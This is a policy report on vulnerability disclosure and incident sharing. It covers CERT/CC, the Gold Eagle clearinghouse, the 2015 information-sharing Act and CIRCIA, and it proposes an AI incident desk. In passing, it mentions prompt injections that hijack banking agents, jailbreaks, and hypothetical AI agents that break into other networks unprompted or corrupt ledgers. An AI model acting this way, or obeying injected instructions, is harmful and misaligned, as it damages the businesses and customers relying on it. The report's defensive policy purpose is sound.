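Reports now arrive through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform that CERT/CC opened in 2020 to replace long chains of encrypted email. CISA's analysts also use it. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a presentation published by Open Charge Alliance, describes their routine. They take reports from researchers and vendors, and also look for flaws disclosed in public sources or found through CISA's own analysis. Before opening a case, an analyst checks that the report is new by searching old cases and the public catalogue of known flaws.

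The analyst next puts the researcher in touch with the vendor and asks the vendor to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do. A chart from CISA shows that the flaw also gets a severity score and a unique number, so that defenders everywhere know they are discussing the same flaw.

CERT/CC counts its 45 days from the initial report. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. Its public note describes the flaw and any fix or workaround. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in August 2026 CERT/CC published two flaws in Kaltura's video player that could let a stranger read files on a server and run code there, although no patch existed. CERT/CC cannot fine Kaltura or order it to do anything, so publication is the only pressure it can apply. Vendors take it seriously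 because both their customers and attackers read the notes.

A flaw stays secret until then only if nobody who knows about it leaks it. In October, details of two severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, leaked two days before the planned disclosure, and PHP's maintainers had to publish early. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that secrecy now matters much less anyway, because attackers can ask a language model to find the same flaw. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks the scarce resource is now the work of deciding which reports are real. An outsider can help with that only where trust already exists. If so, a coordinator's judgement and contacts have become more valuable, though the secrecy it offers has become less so.

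### What the university home adds

CERT/CC can't open a case against a software company and doesn't sell a rival product, so the company's engineers can more safely admit to its analysts that a product is badly broken. These advantages are limited, because the federal government funds the work and Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC, has to answer subpoenas like anyone else.

In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran computers on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, as part of a Pentagon-funded project. They recorded some users' internet addresses. The FBI obtained the data with a subpoena, and a federal judge confirmed in 2016 that investigators had used it to identify a defendant. The Tor Project, which maintains the network, accused the university of attacking its users. The institute had no enforcement powers, but its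 information still reached people who did, and only a rule about how others may use the information could have prevented that.

It is also hard to say how much of CERT/CC's success comes from its independence. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, reports flaws to Google's direct competitors and usually gives them 90 days before it publishes. Project Zero is not neutral, yet by Google's figures vendors fix nearly all the flaws in time. Technical skill and a believable deadline may therefore explain much of the cooperation that seems to come from trust in a neutral body.

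But Project Zero and CERT/CC mostly tell companies about flaws that outsiders found. An AI incident desk would need developers to voluntarily report failures that nobody outside the company knows about, so fear of punishment should matter much more.

### The flaw the NSA kept

The NSA defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, often with the same knowledge. It found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The NSA warned the company only after learning that the tool had probably been stolen.

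Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. On 12 May, hackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later tied the hackers to North Korea.

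The hospitals that WannaCry infected share the blame, because they had not installed a two-month-old patch or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Still, Microsoft could have had years instead of weeks to get the fix out if the NSA had reported the flaw sooner. CERT/CC's neutrality didn't help, since nobody had reported the flaw to it. The conflict arose because the NSA wanted to keep using the flaw, and it had nothing to do with enforcement.

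The United States manages this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It dates from around 2010, and the White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the decision. A board then weighs how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, what harm an attacker could do with it, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it. The board includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. If its members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days of a decision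 to disclose, and each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

This at least includes people whose job is defence in the discussion. The charter favours disclosure, but agreements with partners can keep a flaw secret, and outsiders have little information for checking the results. The first unclassified figures listed 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year but left out how many were kept secret. The NSA does seem to want a better reputation with vendors. In January 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, unusually, accepted public credit for it.

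### How Britain and Australia separate the roles

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, helps organisations during attacks and cannot fine them. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can fine a firm that failed to protect personal data up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm under attack might reasonably wonder whether the ICO would learn what it told the NCSC. In September 2023 the two bodies signed an agreement under which the NCSC will not pass on what a firm has told it about an incident without first seeking the firm's consent. The ICO agreed to recognise cooperation with the NCSC when it sets penalties.

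The ICO's treatment of Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the National Health Service, shows that a regulator can penalise a company and still give it credit for seeking help. In 2022 hackers entered Advanced's systems through an account that lacked multi-factor authentication and took data on 79,404 people. The ICO proposed a fine of £6.09 million for the company's negligence, then settled on £3.07 million in March 2025, citing its cooperation with the NCSC among the reasons. However, the attack came a year before the agreement, so the case can't show that the agreement led anyone to ask for help.

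Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations respond to cyber incidents, is separate from the regulators but is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ keeps some software flaws secret for its own use, and has its own "equities process" for deciding which to disclose.

Australia's cyber agency is also part of its signals intelligence service, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). In 2021 its head, Rachel Noble, told a parliamentary committee about an attack on a nationally known company. ASD learned of the attack from the press, then spent days dealing with the company's lawyers to get basic information about its network. Two weeks in, ASD could still offer only generic advice, and three months later the company was infected again.

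In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a "limited use" rule. When a firm volunteers information about an incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, or to the National Cyber Security Coordinator who manages the government's response, they may share it only for listed purposes, such as helping the firm or warning others. Recipients may not use it to investigate or penalise most civil and regulatory breaches by that firm, though they may use it to investigate crimes. Courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the firm. Regulators keep their ordinary powers to demand the same facts from the firm, so the rule gives firms much less protection than a safe harbor would.

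The Australian design is stronger than the British one because changing it would require amending a statute, whereas two British agencies can rewrite their agreement themselves. The Australian restriction also applies to anyone who receives the information. It is unclear whether firms share more information as a result, and neither government appears to have published an evaluation that would answer the question. ASD responded to more than 1,200 incidents in the year to June 2025, 11% more than the year before, but there may just have been more attacks.

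Critics of separation worry that it protects negligent firms. A company might tell the cyber agency that it had ignored a warning for months, while the regulator, unable to use that report, never learns what to investigate. The company's customers might never find out either. The British and Australian answer is that the company still has the original emails and logs, and a regulator can demand them. That is a good answer where a capable regulator exists, but the United States has no general AI regulator yet. If it adopted a limited use rule without one, the protected channel might be the government's only way to get this information.

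### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the US government began what amounts to an experiment in combining help with enforcement. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse called for by the June executive order, takes reports of AI-found flaws through CERT/CC's system but answers to the Treasury, a department that punishes companies. The Treasury includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which penalises breaches of the money-laundering rules. The order put the Treasury Secretary in charge of setting up the clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA (Inside Privacy, 2026).

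Participation is voluntary, and the White House (2026) said the project would use "existing authorities and resources". A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will take in reports in bulk and use software to analyse and rank them for CERT/CC. Companies should still report live incidents elsewhere, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

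AI tools are producing a flood of vulnerability reports. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month. The paper comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports Gold Eagle. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he said that most AI-written reports are now decent, which makes them slower to deal with. Each takes hours or days to assess, and many are duplicates because several people have run the same tools.

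A clearinghouse could do that sorting once for everyone. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would have "real value if it is executed well". Government can also contribute knowledge that vendors lack about which flaws foreign hackers are likely to want. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that he expects small operators such as towns, which cannot hunt for flaws themselves, to benefit most.

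One argument for choosing the Treasury in particular is that large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos. *The Trump AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Much Shelist, calls the choice smart because the department's closeness to bank regulators makes banks the clearinghouse's main constituency. That closeness might also make a bank's lawyer wary of the choice. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO he thinks firms will hesitate most to share flaws that have no fix yet, which are the ones defenders most need to hear about.

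Moussouris objects to the Treasury's role because coordination depends on trust. Researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". VINCE partly addresses this concern, since researchers who send reports there still deal with the people at Carnegie Mellon, but it is less reassuring to a bank that wonders who else can read the reports. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that, at launch, the administration had not said who would run the project day to day or how it would protect the data.

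Moussouris said CERT/CC also has too few analysts for a programme of this size, and that without more money, reports could go unread for weeks or months. That would weaken the 45-day deadline, because it could pass before anyone opened the report.

Moussouris also warned, in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, that a store of unpatched flaws gives attackers one "bug jackpot" instead of a thousand separate targets. FDD shares that worry. *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers broke into FinCEN in November, and that the bureau took systems offline and had not said what information the hackers might have reached. The breach is poor evidence about VINCE's security, because Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE and nothing public connects the breach to Gold Eagle. But the breach probably won't reassure a bank's security chief who is deciding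 whether to send the Treasury's project an unpatched flaw.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, would not have built Gold Eagle. Stamos thinks the private sector is coordinating well. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat all started their own projects in the weeks around the launch. Stamos points out that Congress gave CISA whatever role government does have, and favors restaffing the agency and rebuilding its relationships. This argument is partly about trust, since those relationships took years to build, and partly about staffing, which would matter wherever the clearinghouse was based.

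Another complaint is that Gold Eagle speeds up the wrong step. Several practitioners said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that finding flaws is no longer the hard part, and that coordination does not supply the engineers who install fixes. Moussouris noted that Anthropic's public tally showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws. If they are right, Gold Eagle could achieve little even if everyone trusts it.

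By early December the government had published no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to fix. Moussouris had urged it to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the project had helped. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House said in November it was reorganising its cyber structure after a shake-up, so Gold Eagle's leadership may also change. The best measure of trust would be how often banks report unfixed flaws in their own systems rather than in someone else's software.

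### Where an AI incident desk should sit

Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cyber coordinator, told CyberScoop (*White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*) that government could probably copy some existing channels for AI threats, but that policymakers still have much to learn about them. The record gives fairly good reasons to copy CERT/CC's lack of enforcement powers, and to add a legal limit on how the information it holds can be used, which the Tor episode showed CERT/CC lacked.

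None of the obvious American agencies is quite the right place for this help. CAISI has no power to punish, and it already works with developers. But it sits in the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic and would house the new regulator under all three bills. Developers would want to know whether the Commerce Secretary could read CAISI's files. CISA had relationships with operators of critical infrastructure before the cuts, but it may not have them now.

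The NSA has deep technical skill and a Super Intelligence Security Center, but it also has a reason to keep flaws secret, as it did with the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue exploit. A jailbreak that makes a rival country's model ignore its safeguards could be as useful to a spy as a Windows flaw, and might well work on American models too. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government uses to decide whether to disclose flaws, may not cover jailbreaks. Its 2017 charter excludes misuse of a device's available features, and an official who wanted to keep a jailbreak secret could argue that a cleverly worded request is only misuse of this kind. An intelligence agency could advise an incident desk, but it should not run one until the government has settled whether the process covers jailbreaks.

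Carnegie Mellon has had a response team for AI security since 2023, and a federally funded centre of that kind looks like the best place for the desk, if it has enough analysts. The desk would need a statutory rule like Australia's, letting officials use a developer's report to contain an incident and warn others but not to penalise the developer. A separate regulator would need its own power to demand the original documents. This separation is the design's biggest departure from Ortega's single agency, which would take a developer's emergency call and later investigate that developer.

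In the case of the five banks, the developer could send its logs to the desk at midnight, and the desk could warn an insurer whose agent had begun to behave the same way. If an official had to order the model offline, the desk could tell them what was happening, because containment is a permitted use. On Friday the regulator would have to ask the developer for a separate copy of the logs. The developer may have deleted them by then, because some contracts require developers to delete customers' data. So a call to the desk should also oblige the developer to preserve the original logs, including any that make it look bad.

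## Does legal protection make firms share useful information?

Australia has limited what officials may do with a company's incident report only since 2024. The United States has had a similar rule for cyber threat data since the 2015 Act became law that December, and the Act also protects firms from lawsuits. The US law therefore provides a decade of evidence on whether firms share more when the law protects them, and whether anybody can use what they share.

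### What the Act protects

Suppose the developer in the bank case finds that an instruction hidden in a payment reference hijacked the agent. It wants to send the text of that instruction to other banks, rival developers and the government. It has no duty to, but the Act removes several reasons its lawyers might object.

The Act's most basic provision lets a company share threat data for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as it first removes personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, counts 22 states that have passed comprehensive privacy laws since the Act took effect. These laws often treat internet addresses and browsing histories as personal data. Most have an exception for security work, but California's is narrower. While the Act is in force, the developer can pass on the attacker's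 internet address without checking each state's law.

Courts must also promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing itself. Under this part of the U.S. Code, this protection covers data sent to the federal government only if it goes through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with a few exceptions, such as a firm's talks with its own regulator. According to guidance from CISA (2024), a firm may be allowed to share information in situations where it isn't protected from lawsuits.

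This limit matters for AI because the developers' main technical contact in government is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. If the developer emailed the hidden instruction to CAISI, the Act would permit the email but would not get a resulting lawsuit dismissed. The president could fix this without a new law by certifying to Congress, 30 days in advance, that another agency needs to run a second channel. Commerce would be eligible to run it, but the Act excludes the Defense Department and the NSA by name.

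The antitrust exemption lets rivals exchange data and help one another investigate an attack. They still may not fix prices, divide up markets, organise boycotts, or swap customer lists or plans for future competition.

The remaining protections, in an adjoining part of the U.S. Code, cover what the government does with the data. Officials must withhold it from public records requests. Giving data to the federal government does not waive a firm's legal privilege or trade secret protection, but this clause does not cover data the firm sends to a rival or a customer. The ban on using the data against a firm's lawful activities applies to federal, state and local authorities. Officials may use the data to write general rules on cybersecurity and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. As in Australia, a regulator with other legal powers can still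 demand the same facts from the firm.

### Which AI incidents produce threat data

All of this applies only to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The definitions in the U.S. Code (2024) concern threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems and the information in them. They exclude any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". The answers below are based on a plain reading of the definitions, and a court might disagree with some.

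| Information about an AI system | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection that hijacks an agent | Yes | It is a way of defeating a security control |
| The method a thief used to copy a model's weights | Yes | The theft breached the confidentiality of a system |
| A jailbreak that exposes another customer's data | Yes | The data was on a system that the jailbreak compromised |
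| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon | Doubtful | The safety filter protects the public more than it protects the system |
| Distillation through ordinary accounts | Doubtful | The account holders may only have broken the terms of service |
| An agent that breaks into another company's network unprompted | Probably | A threat needs an unauthorised effort, but not necessarily a human attacker |
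| An agent that corrupts a ledger it had permission to edit | Probably not | Nobody got past a security control |
| A test showing that a model could help to make a pathogen | No | The danger is to people, not to an information system |

The jailbreak cases could go either way. A developer could argue that making a model do what its operator has forbidden damages the integrity of a system. The exclusion also mentions only consumer terms, so it might not apply to a business customer. But a cautious lawyer would not want a client to pay to test these arguments in court.

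Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he urged Congress to add terms for things like distillation. A House bill to renew the Act would have extended some protections to firms that use AI for cybersecurity. That would help a bank that uses AI to detect intruders, but not one whose own AI has gone wrong.

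### Most participants left the automated system

The Act also ordered DHS to build a system for exchanging threat data in real time. CISA runs this system, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free and voluntary. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. Machines can then exchange indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, without a person reading them first.

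The Internet Governance Project, which thinks the Act has failed, relies heavily on the fact that AIS had only 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants in 2024. It puts the fall since 2020 at 65%. Yearly figures from the department's inspector general, in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), show that this is right:

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
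|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Act was in force throughout this period, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. Federal agencies have much less to fear from lawsuits than companies do, yet the number of participating agencies also fell by 65%. Legal risk seems unlikely to have driven either group away. The participant count understates the system's reach, since an ISAC counts as one participant but may pass the data on to many members.

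The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been under 2.3 million, less than a fifth of the 2020 figure. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so many organisations may have contributed, but their contributions all depend on one connection. CISA had already lost one such connection in 2022, when a federal partner that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped, and the total fell by 92%.

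Sharing many indicators does little good if nobody can act on them. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the data. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) quotes the finding that the quality "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". A hospital can't tell from an internet address alone who is using it, what they are after, or what might break if the hospital blocks it.

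All the non-federal participants whom the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 review said they found AIS useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants asked for their views gave them, and those who had left were presumably less enthusiastic. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024.

Other official reviews are more favorable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing. The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies found in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. They mostly checked whether agencies had adequate policies, handled data properly and passed it on in time. These checks don't show whether the data stopped any attacks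 or whether companies would have shared it without the Act.

The joint review also shows that much sharing happens outside AIS, through email, written reports and meetings with officials. The Energy Department's programme collects threat data from devices at the edges of energy companies' networks and sends reports back to the industry. The Treasury, which now oversees Gold Eagle, did not use AIS to receive data, and in May 2024 it launched its own feed for banks. The decline of AIS is therefore good evidence that this one product did badly, but weaker evidence that firms stopped sharing information with government.

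### Why industry groups may do better

The ISACs began long before the Act. The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999. In 2012 and 2013, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with junk traffic, moving from bank to bank. Banks used FS-ISAC to tell the likely next targets what had worked against the attacks. They did so at least two years before Congress gave them the Act's protection.

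An ISAC has advantages over a national feed. Its members run similar systems and attract the same criminals, so one member's warning is likely to be relevant to the others. Its analysts can phone the sender to ask what an indicator means. Members also get to know one another, and they will eventually complain to a bank that never contributes.

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute. CISA can't easily copy that rule, because the 2015 Act doesn't let federal agencies make access to indicators depend on what a firm submits. Congress presumably wanted to keep officials from using access to extract data from companies. But a free feed with no duty to contribute encourages firms to use it without sharing anything themselves, which may be one reason AIS came to depend on so few sources.

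However, nobody seems to have carefully compared ISACs with AIS. Much of the praise for ISACs comes from the people who run them, and their most active members tend to be large firms that would have good security anyway. The best evidence that ISACs are more useful is probably that banks pay dues to belong to FS-ISAC, while most participants left AIS although it was free. Paying members must expect something useful in return, but they may value the contacts and training as much as the threat data.

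The ISACs may still need the Act, even though they started before it. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that many of their current arrangements cite it as a foundation, and most of the state privacy laws that now worry lawyers didn't exist in 2012.

### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress has let the Act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a blog post that draws on CISA's guidance. If firms share because of legal protection, sharing should have dropped during the lapses and recovered afterwards.

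Lawyers advised caution after CISA 2015 lapsed. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* said that sharing was still lawful but riskier. Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that companies suspend any sharing that might break a federal or state law unless an exception applied. According to FDD (2026), some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not answer.

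No public figures show a collapse in sharing. A year after the first lapse, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That is plausible, because firms with contracts and connected servers already in place have to make an effort to stop, while firms considering joining can wait.

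The lapses are a poor test of whether legal protection matters, though. The second lasted three days, too short for most legal departments to change anything. The first coincided with a government shutdown, when CISA had planned to send about two thirds of its staff home, and with the end of federal funding for the ISAC that serves state and local governments. If sharing had fallen then, it would have been hard to know why. Firms also expected Congress to renew the Act, and one Senate bill would have applied the protections retroactively. Daniel mostly sees security companies, whose business depends on threat data. A hospital with a small security team and a cautious lawyer may have behaved differently.

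The lapses are therefore evidence against the claim that sharing would stop without the Act. They don't rule out a modest fall in sharing, or a larger one if Congress let the protection expire permanently.

### The Senate dispute

Few members of Congress object to what the Act does. The long delay comes mainly from Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He wants any long-term renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about CISA's past work on disinformation, which the 2015 Act did not create. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which has the same acronym. Peters has sponsored a bipartisan bill to extend the Act for ten years without changes, and the Trump administration has also asked for a straightforward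 renewal.

Congress has relied on short extensions of the information-sharing law, and the latest runs out on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups wrote to congressional negotiators on 1 November to ask for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. That renewal is in the House version of the bill but not the Senate's.

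On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, a bipartisan bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and also extend the Act. In *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, Matishak (2026) expects Senator Maggie Hassan to lead the committee once Democrats take control in January. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it has for some time.

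### Which legal fears are realistic

The Internet Governance Project makes a good case on antitrust. It relies on a 2014 joint statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treat technical data about an attack as very different from data on prices or output. For example, when one bank tells another about a malicious website, that doesn't help either bank charge more.

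The statement binds only the two agencies, and private parties can also sue under antitrust law. More importantly, antitrust is only one of firms' fears. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the Act's growing importance to state privacy laws and class actions over data, which the Project's argument doesn't address. AI developers have particular reason to worry about these laws and lawsuits, because the evidence of misuse is often a customer's own conversation with a model.

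AI also makes the antitrust question harder. Suppose one developer warns another that its next model, due in the spring, can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The warning also discloses a product plan. If the two then agree to hold back their models until they have a safeguard, they are rivals agreeing to limit what they sell, though for a good reason. The 2014 statement doesn't cover this, and the 2015 Act expressly doesn't permit exchanges about "future competitive planning". Renewing the Act wouldn't remove this difficulty.

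GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) is based partly on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI, and better sharing of threat information is one of the study's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts blamed uncertainty over liability for much of the reluctance to share information about AI tools. It also says that AI-specific threats are hard to report because the Act is old.

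This is useful evidence of what worries people in the field, but it does not measure how much more they would share with better protection. Some may cite legal risk because it is easier than admitting they do not want to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure.

### The loss of a protected forum

Some useful information isn't an indicator. After the bank failure, executives and officials might want to discuss which other industries run the same kind of agent and whether to switch it off. Government and industry used to hold such conversations through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS created the council in 2006, exempted it from the law that generally opens advisory committees' meetings to the public, and abolished it in March 2025.

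The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) replaced CIPAC about 15 months later. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the notice establishing ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protections that CIPAC gave participants. Under CIPAC, executives had felt they could discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

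ANCHOR-CI, the new forum, may be better than CIPAC in other ways. CIPAC's charter never explicitly covered cybersecurity. During planning for the new forum, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency wanted to convene groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place before. AI agents in banking would be a suitable topic. So far, the only evidence that the old legal protection mattered is that industry representatives say they miss it. Attendance and candour at ANCHOR-CI could help show how much it mattered, if someone keeps a record of them.

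### What AI developers share

Frontier developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in March 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That month the Forum announced that all of them had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, including ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement did not give the government, or a bank that uses their models, a right to the same information.

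The 2015 Act covers most information about unauthorised access, some about vulnerabilities and hardly any about dangerous capabilities. Yet the Forum's members agreed to share all three. That suggests a small group can agree to share without full statutory protection, perhaps because each member expects to need a warning someday. The Forum has published little about how many warnings members send or what members did with those they received, so outsiders can't tell how much members share in practice or whether lawyers hold back the most serious warnings.

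The government's plan has moved slowly. Under the July 2025 AI Action Plan, DHS is to set up an AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry, and it could pass a developer's warning to the banks, hospitals and power companies that use the model. Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was under review, that there was no timeline, and that the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel a need to set up a parallel group later. Companies already have such a group, the Frontier Model Forum, and the government does not appear to have opened its centre since.

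The cybersecurity record suggests building the AI-ISAC around its members and analysts first. A private organisation could require each developer to share information in order to receive it, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. Its analysts could explain each warning so that a bank, for example, knows which permissions to remove from its agent. It could probably start by sharing information about prompt injections and account abuse under existing law.

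Congress could then extend the Act's definitions to cover jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and agents that malfunction without an attacker. That would be worth doing even if it persuaded only a few more firms to share, because the government would give up little. Regulators could still demand the original records, and a customer could still sue over the harm itself. Congress would need to word any exemption carefully so that developers could warn each other about a model but not agree on when to sell it.

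A developer that decides it doesn't need an information-sharing group's warnings will share nothing with the group, even if the group has good analysts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) raises the possibility of requiring some firms to share, such as cloud providers and security companies that see threats across many customers. Frontier developers would fit that description well.

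## Do reporting duties give government information it can act on?

In March 2022 Congress decided that it could not rely on voluntary reports of cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which will require the companies that run such services to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than four years later, no company has had to file a report under the law because the government has not finished the rule needed to put the requirement into effect.

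There was a good case for a reporting duty. In 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about a fifth of the victims had contacted law enforcement. That figure covers only one gang, but officials can rarely compare the reports they receive with the attacks that took place.

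### The American law that has not started

Under CIRCIA, a company must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. As Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 covers any company in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, along with some smaller ones. The rule would apply even if an attack hit only an office system unrelated to the critical service. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organisations. CISA expected them to send about 210,000 reports by 2033.

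The law protects these reports more strongly than the 2015 Act protects shared threat data. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars federal, state and local authorities from using a report to regulate the company that sent it, unless a regulator has said companies can meet its own requirements by reporting to CISA. The report is exempt from public records laws, and nobody can sue a company for filing it. Courts cannot admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence, but they can admit the company's ordinary emails and logs.

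If a company does not report, CISA may ask it for the information, and these protections still cover its answer. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA may issue a subpoena and can pass what it obtains that way to prosecutors or regulators for use against the company. Reporting on time is therefore the company's safest course, and the arrangement seems a sensible way to combine protection with compulsion.

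CISA must check each report immediately for links to a continuing threat and, where that would help, warn other organisations without naming the victim. Other federal agencies that receive incident reports must pass them to CISA within 24 hours.

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It held public meetings in June 2026 and sent the rule to the White House on 1 October. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule was still there on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the text is not public, so it is unclear how far CISA changed its proposal.

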